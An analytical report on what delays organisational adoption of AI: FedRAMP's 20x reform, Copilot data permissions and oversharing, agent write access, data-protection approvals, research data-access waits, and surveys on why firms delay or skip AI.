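A much smaller team finished nearly three times as many reviews, so extra staff don't explain the increase either. FedRAMP had 28 employees in September 2025 after losing more than 50 during the fiscal year, according to MeriTalk's *Waterman Teases New FedRAMP Cybersecurity Service for 2026*. The shift of staff and the lighter standard happened at about the same time, so the published figures cannot show how much each change contributed.

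The FedRAMP episode is good evidence that an institution can remove most of a long queue within a year without better AI. FedRAMP doesn't attribute any of the gain to AI tools, so the episode isn't evidence that better AI would have the same effect. A company whose review time is mostly work rather than waiting also couldn't expect a similar improvement from reorganising its staff.

### Automated checks under 20x

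On the traditional route, a supplier might write several paragraphs about how it encrypts stored files. Under FedRAMP 20x, it could instead run a program that checks every storage system's encryption setting and records the results in a machine-readable format. The program runs repeatedly, so the evidence stays current. FedRAMP sets the goals in a list of "Key Security Indicators" and aims to have software check more than 80% of the requirements. Suppliers using 20x also no longer need a sponsoring agency.

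The first pilot covered services that handle low-risk data. FedRAMP received 26 complete packages by 18 August 2025. Its timeline lists an initial 12 authorisations from them, while its review of the year gives 13 by 30 September. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, demand was higher than expected, and the team finished reviewing only 13 packages in that time. All or nearly all of those 13 therefore passed, and dividing the authorisations by all 26 packages would understate the pass rate.

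The other 13 suppliers had automated their evidence but still had to wait for a person to review it. A government shutdown then interrupted the reviews from 1 October to 13 November, so these suppliers waited at least twelve weeks in total for reasons unrelated to the quality of their products.

A second pilot, for moderate-risk services, ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and produced eight early authorisations from 14 submissions. FedRAMP (2026) reported that its reviews went faster when suppliers gave reviewers prompt access to the evidence, kept the files in a consistent format and briefly explained each item's purpose. Reviews were also faster when the outside assessor had already read the code behind the automated checks.

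FedRAMP published rules for general use in June 2026, and Fitzgerald expects that a new set will likely replace them each year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) calls them a major overhaul that replaces much of the older documentation with a single set of requirements. The rules rename authorisations "certifications" and replace the old levels with four classes. Class A is a new entry level, and Classes B, C and D correspond to the old low, moderate and high levels. FedRAMP (2026) explained in July that a supplier can enter Class A with a SOC 2 Type II report. A start-up that enters this way must therefore first wait the fixed period that the report requires. Once a Class A supplier has a federal customer, it must begin moving to a higher class within 12 months.

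Applications for Classes B and C opened on 31 August 2026. The AI search company Perplexity received the first full Class C certification 59 days later, on 29 October. It already knew the process, as it had a 20x certification at the low level dated 1 February (FedRAMP, *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform*). *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) lists seven Class A certifications in early November, plus 12 pilot certifications in Class B and 14 in Class C, including one for OpenAI's ChatGPT. Nearly 100 more products had started the process.

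In late November 2026 FedRAMP's marketplace listed 557 certified services, of which 37 had come through 20x and the rest through the traditional route. The total suggests that the record year was partly a one-off. The programme began fiscal 2025 with a little over 350 services and added 144, reaching about 495. The net gain over the next 14 months was only about 60, although some services may have left the list. With no backlog to work through, FedRAMP can certify services only as fast as suppliers submit them.

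The White House budget office ordered FedRAMP to modernise in July 2024, but the first full certification at the most common level did not come until 27 months later. FedRAMP has yet to open applications for the highest class under 20x, and was still consulting on a pilot for it in October 2026.

### The priority track for AI

In August 2025 a council of federal chief information officers asked FedRAMP to prioritize AI services. In response, GSA announced a priority track for chatbots and similar assistants that federal staff would use routinely. To qualify, a product had to be in demand within government and available through GSA's main framework contract. The supplier also had to be able to meet the 20x pilot requirements within two months of qualifying.

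ChatGPT joined FedRAMP's priority list on 2 September 2025. In December, FedRAMP's director still expected the three services that had qualified by then to finish in January, according to an open letter (FedRAMP, 2025). The government shutdown accounts for about six weeks of that time. FedRAMP also planned to act as the assessor for the first time, so these suppliers would not have to hire an outside firm.

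Giving some suppliers priority shortens their wait but makes others wait longer. GSA acknowledged that the focus on AI would affect the timing of FedRAMP's other projects. The priority track selected products by type and demand rather than by model capability. Pressure from senior leaders can also speed up approval for use on military networks, which have their own procedure.

### What the 30 days leave out

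FedRAMP's best-known target is to authorise a qualified service within 30 days. In June 2025 FedRAMP said it was meeting the target, and in December it was handling traditional packages even faster. But the 30 days begin when the supplier submits a finished package, so they exclude all the work the supplier does before then.

The time taken by the steps before the final review can be roughly estimated from the old durations. If the whole process took two to three years and the final review took one to two of them, then finding a sponsor, the paperwork, the outside assessment and the agency's own review took about a year. Even if the final review were cut to a month, a supplier on the traditional route would still need more than twelve months from start to finish.

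The 20x route should shorten preparation as well, because suppliers need no sponsor and have much less to write. FedTech reports that pilot participants obtained authorisations in under two months, but does not specify when that period begins. FedRAMP published its draft indicators on 24 April 2025 and stopped accepting packages on 18 August, so the first 26 suppliers assembled their evidence in less than four months.

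These suppliers were probably quicker than most, because they had volunteered and the largest group among them made compliance software. Other suppliers may have to rebuild parts of their systems before a program can check them. FedRAMP found that participants had to involve their engineers heavily, so some of the work moved to them from the people who write compliance documents. Better AI coding tools might reduce the engineering time.

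After a service is certified, each agency still has to decide whether it suits the agency's own purpose and data. A FedRAMP official quoted by Fitzgerald said that certification is "not a blanket approval" for any use across the government. Agencies made 350 such decisions in fiscal 2025 by reusing assessments that FedRAMP already held, but the programme's figures don't include how long the decisions took.

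### Faster reviews and weaker assurance

If FedRAMP got faster by checking less, some of the time it saved had previously contributed to security. Its budget shrank as its output rose, and it says it now runs with "an absolute minimum of support staff". Former employees told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp for the technology industry.

ProPublica also investigated the approval of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud product for sensitive government data. In late 2024 the government's reviewers reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture", because Microsoft had not supplied proper documentation. FedRAMP authorised the product anyway. ProPublica pointed to a conflict of interest in the wider review process, since suppliers choose and pay the firms that assess them.

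Supporters of the reform reply that the old reviews were slow without being especially safe. FedRAMP describes a traditional certification as a judgement at one point in time, based mainly on paperwork, whereas a 20x supplier has to keep proving that its defences work. A former security chief at the Department of Homeland Security makes a similar case in FedScoop, but adds that many suppliers are not ready for the change. FedRAMP's defenders can also argue that it could never eliminate risk, because a risk that is acceptable for a public website may be unacceptable for tax records.

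The GCC High case partly supports this reply. Concerns about the product went back years, and a long review on the traditional route had not produced confidence either. But continuous checking can reassure agencies only about the services that use it, which are 37 of the 557. The 131 traditional authorisations of fiscal 2025 combined the old paperwork with the lighter standard. Even in the second 20x pilot, assessors were unsure how deeply to test.

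The lighter standard also depends on agencies doing more of the work themselves. In June 2026 GAO found that the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration had not fully implemented continuous monitoring of their cloud services (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*). If agencies did this work properly, their own reviews would take up some of the time that FedRAMP saved.

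## Permission to use the organisation's data

An AI sales assistant that has passed its security review still cannot use the company's customer data until somebody connects the assistant to the relevant mailboxes, files and databases and decides what it may show to whom. Security staff use the term "permissioning" for deciding which data a person or program may read or change, and enforcing that decision.

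### How an assistant reaches company data

Microsoft documents how its Copilot assistant applies a user's permissions, and rival products work in broadly the same way. When a salesperson signs in, the company's identity system confirms who they are and which groups they belong to. Copilot then searches with that salesperson's access rights.

Copilot can read the email, chats and documents that the company keeps in Microsoft products. The company can also give it access to a customer database made by another supplier by installing a program called a connector. The connector brings the content into Microsoft's system, along with the rules on who may see each item.

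Microsoft prepares an index in advance because searching every file for each question would be too slow. The index represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search about staff turnover can therefore find a memo that only mentions resignations. Microsoft builds the index automatically and adds new files from shared sites every day. The customer's administrators can't switch it off, but they can exclude particular sites, such as those for payroll.

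The last step is the permission check. According to Microsoft, Copilot uses only items that the user can already view, and it passes the relevant ones to the language model with the question. Microsoft's August 2026 guidance keeps this rule, according to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*. Because the check controls what the model receives, a more capable model gets the same files as a weaker one.

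Connectors add ways for the permission check to fail. According to Microsoft, a change in permissions can take up to 24 hours to reach Copilot, and only a full re-reading of the source picks it up. An administrator can also mark a connector's content as visible to everyone, which overrides the permissions in the original database.

### Old mistakes become easy to find

Suppose that in 2019 a personnel manager saved a PDF of everyone's salary on an internal site so that two colleagues in finance could check it. To avoid adding them one by one, the manager opened the site to "Everyone except external users", a built-in group that covers the whole workforce. This caused no trouble, because nobody else knew the site existed and the file had a dull name.

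Seven years later the company switches on an assistant, and a salesperson asks what the regional managers earn. The index matches the question to the contents of the PDF, the permission check confirms that the salesperson may open it, and the assistant replies with the figures. The system has worked as designed, but the file's permissions had always been wrong, and it had been protected only because it was hard to find.

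Microsoft calls this oversharing and describes it as one of the most common risks in deploying Copilot. Besides company-wide groups, Microsoft lists sharing links and broken inheritance among the causes. A folder normally inherits its permissions from the site that contains it, but if someone gives the folder its own permissions, later corrections to the site's permissions no longer apply to it. A sharing link that works for the whole company doesn't put the file in the shared index, which reduces the risk a little, because only people who have clicked on the link can find the file through Copilot.

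A better model would not fix these permissions. It might even expose more files, because an assistant that understands vague questions is better at finding a salary list with an uninformative name.

### Repairing the permissions

Administrators first have to find the exposed files. Software can list the sites open to large groups and search those sites for patterns such as bank account numbers. But the list doesn't show which sites should be open, such as one with the staff handbook, and which should be restricted, such as one with the salary file.

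Someone who knows a site's content has to decide whether it shares too much, so Microsoft advises administrators to send each site's owner a review request. If the owner has left the company, the administrators have to find a new one. After the review, administrators can remove excessive access and repair broken permission inheritance, as Microsoft recommends for high-risk sites.

In *Episode 1*, a Microsoft guide, Stout (2025) allots two to four days to a pilot, two to four weeks to wider deployment and at least a month to the maintenance that follows. For the pilot, administrators choose up to 100 low-risk sites and can limit Copilot's search to them, so a small group can start within a week while the company is still fixing its other sites. Administrators lift the limit once they have locked down critical sites and labelled sensitive files.

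These are planned times from a company that sells both Copilot and the repair tools. Nobody seems to have published how long such repairs take in practice, and the time probably depends on how soon the site owners do their reviews. If 2,000 sites each need a 15-minute review, the work totals 500 hours, or one hour each for 500 owners, but the repair isn't finished until the slowest owners have done their share.

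### Permission to change records

An assistant that only reads data can run with the user's permissions. If those permissions are set correctly, it can show people only what they could have opened themselves. This approach works much less well for an agent that changes records.

A company may let a salesperson edit any of its 50,000 customer records, because this is simpler than restricting access and it trusts people to change only a few a day. An agent with the same rights could change all 50,000 in an afternoon, so the company has to decide how many records the agent may edit in an hour, a limit it never had to set for salespeople. It also has to decide which fields the agent may change, which changes need a person's approval first, and how to reverse a mistake. Some actions, such as sending an email or paying an invoice, are hard or impossible to reverse.

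To grant write access, the company has to make new rules as well as correct old ones. Copilot's administrators also approve agents separately and can review each agent's permissions and data access, according to Collab365.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), based on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies, gives some idea of how cautiously companies use AI in software development. Seven companies used AI only as an assistant in their regular work. Four gave agents limited tasks, such as reviewing code or analysing faults, and had people or automated tests check the results before anyone relied on them. One of these four, which worked under safety regulation, required two people to evaluate each code review. The twelfth ran several agents together, but people still had to judge the output.

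The interviews were more about trust in the agents' output than about access rights, so they are only indirect evidence about permissions. They also cover a fairly easy case, since developers can test code and restore an earlier version. Still, a main reason for the limits was that the agents' behaviour was hard to predict. A more reliable model would weaken that reason, so the delay in granting write access probably depends more on capability than the delay in granting read access does.

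### The legal steps

Even if every file has the right permissions, the law may restrict what an organisation can do with the contents. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people. In the assessment, the organisation describes what it plans to do and why, considers whether it needs the data, and sets out the risks and safeguards. If it has a data protection officer, it must ask for that person's advice.

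The GDPR sets no deadline for the assessment itself. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the organisation must consult the regulator, which has up to eight weeks to give advice and can add six more in a complex case. The process can be very slow when the product has to change, as in the Dutch universities' repeated assessments of Copilot.

The organisation may also need permission from others. A consulting firm that has promised to keep a client's documents confidential may need the client's consent before it gives them to an AI assistant. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, has a right of co-determination over software that can monitor staff.

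One busy specialist can cause much of the delay. *From concept to approval* describes a Belgian project to combine genomic and health survey data with cancer and socioeconomic records. The workload of the data protection officer at Sciensano, the public health institute involved, helped cause significant delays, as did repeated exchanges with the organisations that held the data. The team first applied for ethical approval in March 2023 and received the last formal approval in May 2024. Some of those 14 months were due to the team widening the study, which meant it had to apply again.

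### Three different "data problems"

When managers say that data problems are holding up their AI project, they may mean that nobody has granted permission to use the data, that the data is scattered or wrong, or that the knowledge the project needs was never written down. A better model could help much more with some of these problems than with others.

A finance department may refuse to let an AI sales assistant see customers' payment histories. A model can draft the request and explain the benefits, but only the head of finance, or whoever is responsible for the data, can grant permission.

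An organisation's data may be scattered or wrong. For example, three databases may hold three different addresses for the same customer. A better model could match the records, notice the contradiction and work out from recent emails which address is current, but only if it had permission to access all three databases. If the customer has moved without telling anyone, even a model with full access could not find the right address in the organisation's records.

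Some useful knowledge exists only in people's heads. An account manager may know that a customer nearly left last year and still resents a late delivery. A capable model could interview the manager and keep notes, or infer some of this from old emails. The manager would still need time to talk, and a reason to share knowledge that may be part of their value to the company.

The companies in Alvanakis Apostolou's study had several of these problems at once. At one company, ordinary search tools answered direct questions about well-organised documents but failed on questions that spanned requirements, regulations and code. An index that recorded how facts in different sources relate gave better results, but staff had to define its boundaries for each use, and a cloud version could reach only files stored in the cloud.

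Some companies could not send confidential data outside, so they often had to run models on their own computers that were smaller and less capable than the large cloud models. A breakthrough in the best cloud models changes little for such companies until a model they can run themselves catches up.

### Anthropic's finding on context

The best-known statistical evidence that access to information limits business use of AI comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed one million exchanges from August 2025 between Claude and software that business customers and developers had built on it. The exchanges were assigned to tasks from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. For each task, the report calculated the average length of the input (everything the customer sent)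 and of Claude's output.

Tasks with longer inputs had longer outputs, but the outputs grew more slowly. The fitted relationship was roughly

ln(output length) = a + 0.38 × ln(input length)

where *a* is a constant. The 0.38 is an elasticity: a task with 1% more input had about 0.38% more output. A task with twice the input had only about 30% more output (2^0.38 ≈ 1.30).

Appel and colleagues use output length as a rough measure of a task's complexity. Customers pay for both input and output, so they have a reason to send only the context a task requires. If complex tasks come with very long inputs, they probably need a lot of context. Appel and colleagues conclude that access to information might constrain complex uses more than the model's capabilities do, and that some companies may first need to reorganise and modernise their data.

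The inference is plausible but has several weak points. Length is a poor measure of complexity for some tasks, since a lawyer's one-line answer may depend on a thousand pages. Input length also accounts for only about 29% of the variation in output length between tasks. The report mentions a rival explanation, that some models perform worse when the input is very long. In that case a better model could do more with the same context, and the limit would be partly due to model capability.

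The data also covers only tasks that customers managed to run, so a company whose legal department refused access to the files does not appear in the sample. The elasticity cannot separate the three data problems. In the report's example, Claude might need both the customer database and what the account executives know but have never recorded to develop a sales strategy for an important customer. The finding is therefore decent evidence that context matters for ambitious uses, but it provides almost no information about how long it takes to get permission to use that context.

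### Surveys of delayed rollouts

Microsoft (2025) told its sales partners that accidental access to confidential data often forces IT departments to slow or pause a Copilot deployment, but gave no figures. AvePoint's *The State of AI* (2025) gives figures from a survey in which Osterman Research asked 775 people directly about delay. The respondents ranged from managers to chief executives and worked in financial services, government and health care, in 26 countries by AvePoint's count.

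The survey asked how long organisations had delayed their generative AI assistants because of data security or data management issues.

| Delay | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None for these reasons | 18.7% |
| 3 months or less | 20.5% |
| 3 to 6 months | 34.8% |
| 7 to 12 months | 21.0% |
| 13 to 24 months | 4.4% |
| More than 24 months | 0.5% |

The 81.3% of organisations that had a delay reported an average of 5.8 months. The published ranges fit that average only if it excludes organisations with no delay. Counting those organisations as zero lowers the average to about 4.7 months.

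AvePoint, which commissioned the survey, sells software that manages and protects company data, so it benefits if data problems look serious. All the respondents were responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes, so they probably notice data problems more than others do. The published figures also aren't entirely consistent. Osterman Research's *The State of AI* (2025), a summary of the same survey, gives the share with delays as 86%, but that appears to be the 85.7% who gave reasons for slowing their rollout, which was a separate question.

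The wording is a bigger problem, because "data security and/or data management" covers both files that too many people can open and files that are out of date. The 5.8 months therefore mix missing permission with bad data. Asked what had slowed the rollout, 68.7% of respondents rated inaccurate output as highly or extremely important, and 68.5% said the same of data security. The option for inaccurate output combined outdated data with hallucinations (false statements that models make up), which a better model would reduce. Every other reason, including the cost of licences, scored between 61% and 65%, so it is hard to say which reason mattered most overall.

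The survey supports the claim that data-related delays of several months are common in these three sectors. It doesn't show how much of that time was spent waiting for permission, or whether a purchase or security review was running at the same time.

### Measured waits

Reading the files is the fast part. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has pointed out that an AI worker, unlike a new employee, could read a company's whole archive in minutes. For example, if a department has 10,000 documents of 1,000 words each, or 10 million words, a model that reads 4,000 words a second would need about 42 minutes. Twenty copies working in parallel would need about two minutes.

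Companies rarely publish how long they take to authorise access to their data, but medical researchers sometimes record how long they wait for government data. To follow up two medical trials in New Zealand, Shahbaz, Harding and colleagues asked eight agencies for records on 859 people, all of whom had consented. *Time and cost of linking administrative datasets for outcomes assessment* (2025) reports that the time from the first enquiry to the first data ranged from 96 to 854 days, with an average of 304. The researchers' own recorded work for all eight agencies took an estimated 25.5 hours.

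The dataset that took longest to obtain covered school support and suspensions. The Ministry of Education took 452 days to approve the request and another 402 to deliver the first data. The researchers spent about three and a half hours on it. Once the ministry had the details it needed to identify the participants, the data arrived within seven days.

The 25 hours understate the work because they leave out legal review of the contracts, the team's weekly meetings and everything the agencies did. They also rest on assumed averages, such as five minutes for a follow-up email. The log therefore can't show how much of the 854 days was queueing time. Several details suggest it was a lot. Shahbaz and colleagues blame part of the delay on the pandemic, health reforms and agencies' inexperience with research requests, and the one agency that refused said it lacked the capacity.

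Waits of many months are common elsewhere too. Researchers typically need 6 to 12 months to get anonymised Irish maternity records, according to *Accessing Anonymised Data from Ireland’s Maternal and Newborn Clinical Management System*. In Sweden, ethical review takes about three months and Statistics Sweden needs about six more to process an order, according to *Long-term electoral participation among Swedish survivors of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami*. *Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland* reports that a Scottish team still had no data in June 2019, after 34 months, and that approval had been by far the longest stage. A pilot for the European Medicines Agency recorded waits of one to 12 months.

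These figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. *UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health records* warns that published "access times" often end with the committee's approval, which may come long before the applicant receives the data. In England, for instance, access cannot begin until the applicant and the health service have both signed a data sharing agreement, according to NHS England's *I want to make an application to access data*.

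They are also a poor guide to how long an ordinary company would take. The researchers were asking outside bodies for sensitive records about other people, whereas a sales department asks colleagues for files that the company already owns. A hospital that wants to connect an assistant to patient records is closer to the researchers' situation. The applicant's own work takes up very little of the wait, and this is the finding most likely to apply to companies.

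Finland shortened the wait by putting one office in charge of permits and giving all applicants the same conditions. A 2019 law created the office, Findata, which issues permits to use health and social data. *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* (van der Meer, Hesam and colleagues, 2026) reports that waits for data from several sources fell from up to 14 months to a few months on average. The median decision in 2024 took 82 days and the fastest took 10, according to Findata figures relayed by the consultancy Quantify Research. Findata's permits are still not in a form that software can interpret.

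The EU is adopting a similar model for health data under *Regulation 2025/327* (2025), which applies in stages from March 2027. An authority must issue a permit within three months, according to Health-RI's *Requesting data (data access)*, a Dutch guide to the new rules. The data must follow within another three months, which the authority can extend once by three more, according to Health-RI's *Preparing data for processing (data preparation)*. A well-organised authority could be much quicker. As with FedRAMP's 30-day target, however, the count begins only when the application is complete, and the Belgian team spent most of its 14 months getting to that point.

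## How much of the total delay these steps account for

The third premise of the argument is that the approval steps account for a large part of the adoption delay. The best test would follow the same AI projects from a model's release to routine use and record the date of each step, but nobody seems to have published such a study. Separate figures for contracts, security reviews and data access can't be added together, because they come from different organisations and the steps overlap. That leaves surveys of delayed projects, official statistics on why firms don't use AI, and simple arithmetic.

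### How long reviews delay AI projects

In April 2026 the research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 152 IT and security leaders for Protegrity, which sells data-security software. *The State of AI Friction* (Steffen, 2026) reports that 126 of them (82.9%) agreed that data security or compliance reviews had delayed moving AI projects into production. Those 126 also said how long the delay had lasted.

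| Delay | Share of the 126 answers | Value assumed for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 4.8% | 0.1 months |
| Weeks | 28.6% | 0.5 months |
| 1 to 3 months | 37.3% | 2 months |
| 4 to 6 months | 22.2% | 5 months |
| 7 to 12 months | 4.8% | 9.5 months |
| More than 12 months | 2.4% | 15 months |

The median answer is in the one-to-three-month band. EMA published only the bands, so estimating a mean requires guessing the typical delay in each. The guesses in the last column, mostly midpoints, give a mean of 2.8 months. Only three people reported a delay of more than a year, but assuming 24 months for each of them instead of 15 would raise the mean to 3.0. Including the 26 people who did not agree, with a delay of zero, would lower the mean from 2.8 to 2.3.

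The 5.8-month average in AvePoint's survey is about twice as long, but it also includes delays from poor data. Both figures come from companies that sell a remedy for the delay.

The survey reflects Protegrity's commercial interest. EMA asked how valuable people would find a product offering "AI-ready data without roadblocks", and Steffen recommends the kinds of data protection that Protegrity sells. The respondents also run or undergo security reviews, so they probably notice them more than a head of sales would.

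The wording probably raised the 82.9%. One delayed project was enough for a person to agree, and people tend to agree with survey statements. Respondents gave a single length of delay for all of their organisation's projects, so some may have reported their worst case. But the answers could also be too low. If a company planned two months for a review that took five, one manager might report a delay of three months and another a delay of five. Time spent on budgets and contracts isn't included.

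EMA also asked what kept AI projects from reaching production and offered seven answers, four of which were approval steps: security reviews, audit and compliance requirements, manual approval of data access, and difficulty securing sensitive data. These four received 65% of the 419 mentions. People choosing at random would have given them 57%, so the result is weak evidence of how much approval matters. Steffen concludes that such obstacles are a bigger problem for companies than model quality, but the survey can't establish this because model quality was not one of the seven answers.

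Reviews in this group delayed many projects by a few months but blocked hardly any. Only 1.3% of the organisations had paused their AI work because of risk or compliance, while 37.5% were extending AI across several departments and another 20.4% were deploying agents.

### Deployments that start with restrictions

A company can also shorten the delay by approving less access at first. It might let the sales assistant read customer records in January but not edit them until the summer. The company then counts as an adopter from January, although part of the benefit arrives months later.

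EMA's results suggest that security concerns often lead organisations to deploy agents with restricted functions. In its survey, 42.8% of respondents said this happened frequently on high-value projects and 38.8% said it happened occasionally. These shares are probably too high, because the only negative answer was for organisations that had not yet tried to deploy agents with system access. A company that had deployed agents without restrictions had no accurate answer to choose.

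Only 19.7% of respondents said their agents could plan and carry out long tasks independently. At 49.3% of the organisations, agents could take specific actions approved in advance, and at 27.0% a person had to approve every action. Steffen attributes this caution to governance rather than the technology.

Some of these restrictions seem to depend on model capability. The most common worry, at 62.5%, was that agents would leak data through their actions, and 44.1% worried about prompt injection. A model that reliably ignored hostile instructions would reduce both risks. Regulatory compliance, which 48.7% named, probably depends much less on capability.

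### Why firms say they don't use AI

Official statisticians have larger samples and no product to sell, but they ask firms for their reasons, not for the length of any delay.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes AI questions that the US Census Bureau added to its regular business survey between November 2025 and February 2026. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly 10% of those asked. Around 18% of firms were using AI in at least one business function. The figure was 32% when weighted by employment, which gives large firms more influence, according to the paper's abstract.

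The Census Bureau asked firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months, about 56% of all US firms, why they had none. Smith (2026), in *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI*, gives the answers for one state, whose AI use is close to the national average. Firms could choose several reasons:

| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share of firms without plans |
|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% |
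| Lack of knowledge | 22% |
| Privacy or security | 22% |
| Technology not mature enough | 13% |
| Too expensive | 7% |
| Lack of skilled staff | 6% |

About 12% of all firms in the state (22% of 56%) therefore gave privacy or security as a reason. Far more saw no use for AI.

These answers are little help in measuring delay, because the Census Bureau asked the question only of firms that did not plan to use AI. The answers show how many firms were put off AI altogether by privacy and security, but they leave out any firm that has chosen a product and is waiting for its security team to review it.

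Firms' plans to use AI provide a rough check on whether approvals take longer than managers expect. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares the share of firms expecting to use AI with the share using it six months later. In late 2025 over 20% expected to, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% did. If approvals often took much longer than managers expected, the second figure should have been lower than the first, as it was in 2023. However, managers may already allow for approval time in their plans, and a firm counts as using AI even if only one team does.

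Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms with at least ten staff why they don't use AI. The percentages people usually quote cover only firms that have considered AI and not adopted it. These made up 11.1% of all firms in 2025, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce. The last column below converts the percentages to shares of all firms. The cost figure comes from AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026).

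| Reason | Firms that considered AI but don't use it | All firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70% | 8% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 54% | 6% |
| Data protection and privacy | 53% | 6% |
| Cost | 38% | 4% |
| Not useful | 18% | 2% |

Data protection is a reason that about 6% of European firms do not use AI. The share rises with size, to 8% of firms with 50 to 249 staff and 9% of larger ones, according to Markeviciute in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*. About 20% of firms already used AI. Another 69% had never considered it, and Eurostat has no data on their reasons.

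Lack of expertise ranks first among barriers in Europe for firms of every size. ONS, Britain's statistics office, also listed it among the most common barriers in June 2026, and fewer firms mentioned regulation. But in Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), cybersecurity or privacy was the most common barrier, at 13.4% of businesses, ahead of cost at 10.6%.

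The categories also overlap. A firm with nobody who can judge an AI supplier's security may report a lack of expertise, even though it needs that expertise to approve the supplier. Conversely, a manager can worry about data protection without having asked a lawyer. The surveys leave out some of the organisations with the heaviest approval steps. Eurostat's figures exclude the financial sector, and the ONS figures exclude finance, public administration, and public education and health.

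Among the European firms in the group, the share calling AI not useful fell from 20.7% to 17.8% between 2024 and 2025, while the share citing data protection rose from 48.8% to 52.7%. Models improved a great deal that year, so the rise fits the idea that these concerns don't depend on the model. But the comparison covers only two years, and firms that adopted AI left the group, so those that remained may have been more worried from the start.

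### Large firms adopt more despite heavier approval

Official surveys find that large firms are ahead of small ones in adopting AI, even though large firms have more approval steps. A five-person firm can buy an AI subscription with a company card in an afternoon, while a large company has a review board, a security team, a procurement department and thousands of shared folders. This suggests that the approval steps are not the main obstacle to adoption.

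| | Small firms using AI | Large firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 2025 | 17% (10 to 49 staff) | 55% (250 or more) |
| UK, June 2026 | 28% (under 10) | 49% (250 or more) |
| US, early 2026 | Under 20% (under 5) | 37% (250 or more) |
| Canada, second quarter of 2026 | 20% (under 5) | 28% (100 or more) |

The American figures are from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. In the EU, the gap between large and small firms grew from 24 percentage points in 2023 to 38 in 2025, according to AI World.

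In the Statistics Canada survey, 30.0% of businesses with at least 100 employees said cybersecurity or privacy concerns limited their use of AI, compared with 11.6% of the smallest businesses, yet the large ones used AI more. Among industries, information and cultural businesses named this barrier most often, at 30.9%, and also had the highest rate of AI use, at 42.3%. Firms probably run into security and privacy problems mainly when they try to use AI, so a high share reporting the barrier can be a sign of adoption.

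The comparison shows that heavier approval steps don't outweigh the other differences between large and small firms. Two of those differences strongly favour large firms, so the steps could still take a long time.

Large firms can more easily afford specialists and can spread the cost of a project over many more staff. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024) suggested economies of scale and cost as explanations for the gap at an earlier date.

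In Canada, 41.4% of the smallest businesses said AI was not relevant to what they do, compared with 21.3% of those with 100 or more employees. Leaving these businesses out removes nearly all of the gap in AI use. Among the rest, about 34% of the smallest (19.9 / 58.6) and 35% of the largest (27.8 / 78.7) used AI, even though the largest have more money and expertise. Heavier approval processes may have cancelled out some of that advantage. This calculation is rough, since a business that has never looked into AI may call it irrelevant.

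The way surveys count adoption also favours large firms. Allen (2026) points out in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, that a firm with many employees is more likely to have somebody using AI, even if the effect on the business is small. Among British adopters, 9% of firms with 250 or more staff told ONS they used AI extensively, compared with 17% of those with fewer than ten. Approval steps could be one reason AI spreads slowly inside large firms, but these firms also have more people to reach and were more often unsure how extensively they used it.

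Allen notes that younger firms tend to be active users of AI and are also more likely to be small, which may explain why the smallest firms use more AI than their size would suggest. Light approval requirements could be another reason. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare firms with similar staff, money and uses for AI but different approval rules.

### The share under short and long rollouts

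The approval steps can run at the same time, so the total delay is usually shorter than the sum of their lengths. Suppose the contract for the sales assistant takes three months, the security review two and the data permissions four. The steps would take nine months one after another, but four if all three began on the same day. If the data owners refused to start until the security review had finished, and the contract was negotiated in the meantime, the steps would take six months.

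The company then rolls out the assistant by connecting it to its other systems, changing how salespeople work and training them. Kristina McElheran, a management researcher quoted by MIT Sloan, attributes slow adjustment to routine, because few people redesign their work from scratch. Much of the adoption delay seems to come after a firm first uses AI. Only 10% of British adopters with at least ten staff used it extensively in June 2026. The average number of AI technologies per adopter had risen only from 1.4 to 1.6 since late 2023.

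If approval takes A months and the rollout after it takes R months, the share that approval accounts for is

share = A / (A + R)

The table applies this formula to rollouts of one to three years. The inputs are illustrative. A three-month delay is close to the mean in EMA's survey, and an organisation that takes the steps one at a time could face a nine-month delay.

| | 12-month rollout | 24-month rollout | 36-month rollout |
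|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months of approval | 20% | 11% | 8% |
| 6 months of approval | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| 9 months of approval | 43% | 27% | 20% |

The table leaves out the time between a model's release and the department's request, which is also part of the adoption delay. If approval takes six months and rollout takes two years, approval is 20% of the total. Adding a year for the company to notice the product and decide to request it lowers that share to 14%. For the many firms that have never considered AI, this early period is the whole delay so far.

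Repeated approvals raise approval's share of the total delay. A company might approve the assistant for email first and later require separate permission for the customer database, the billing system and the right to change records. If each later approval stops the rollout for two months, and all three fall within the 24 months, they add six months to the six spent on the first approval. Approval then takes up 12 of the 30 months, or 40%.

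The share would also rise if a better model shortened everything else. If an assistant needed so little training and integration that the rollout took six months instead of 24, six months of approval would be half of the total, even though approval was no slower than before. The third premise could therefore become more accurate as AI improves.

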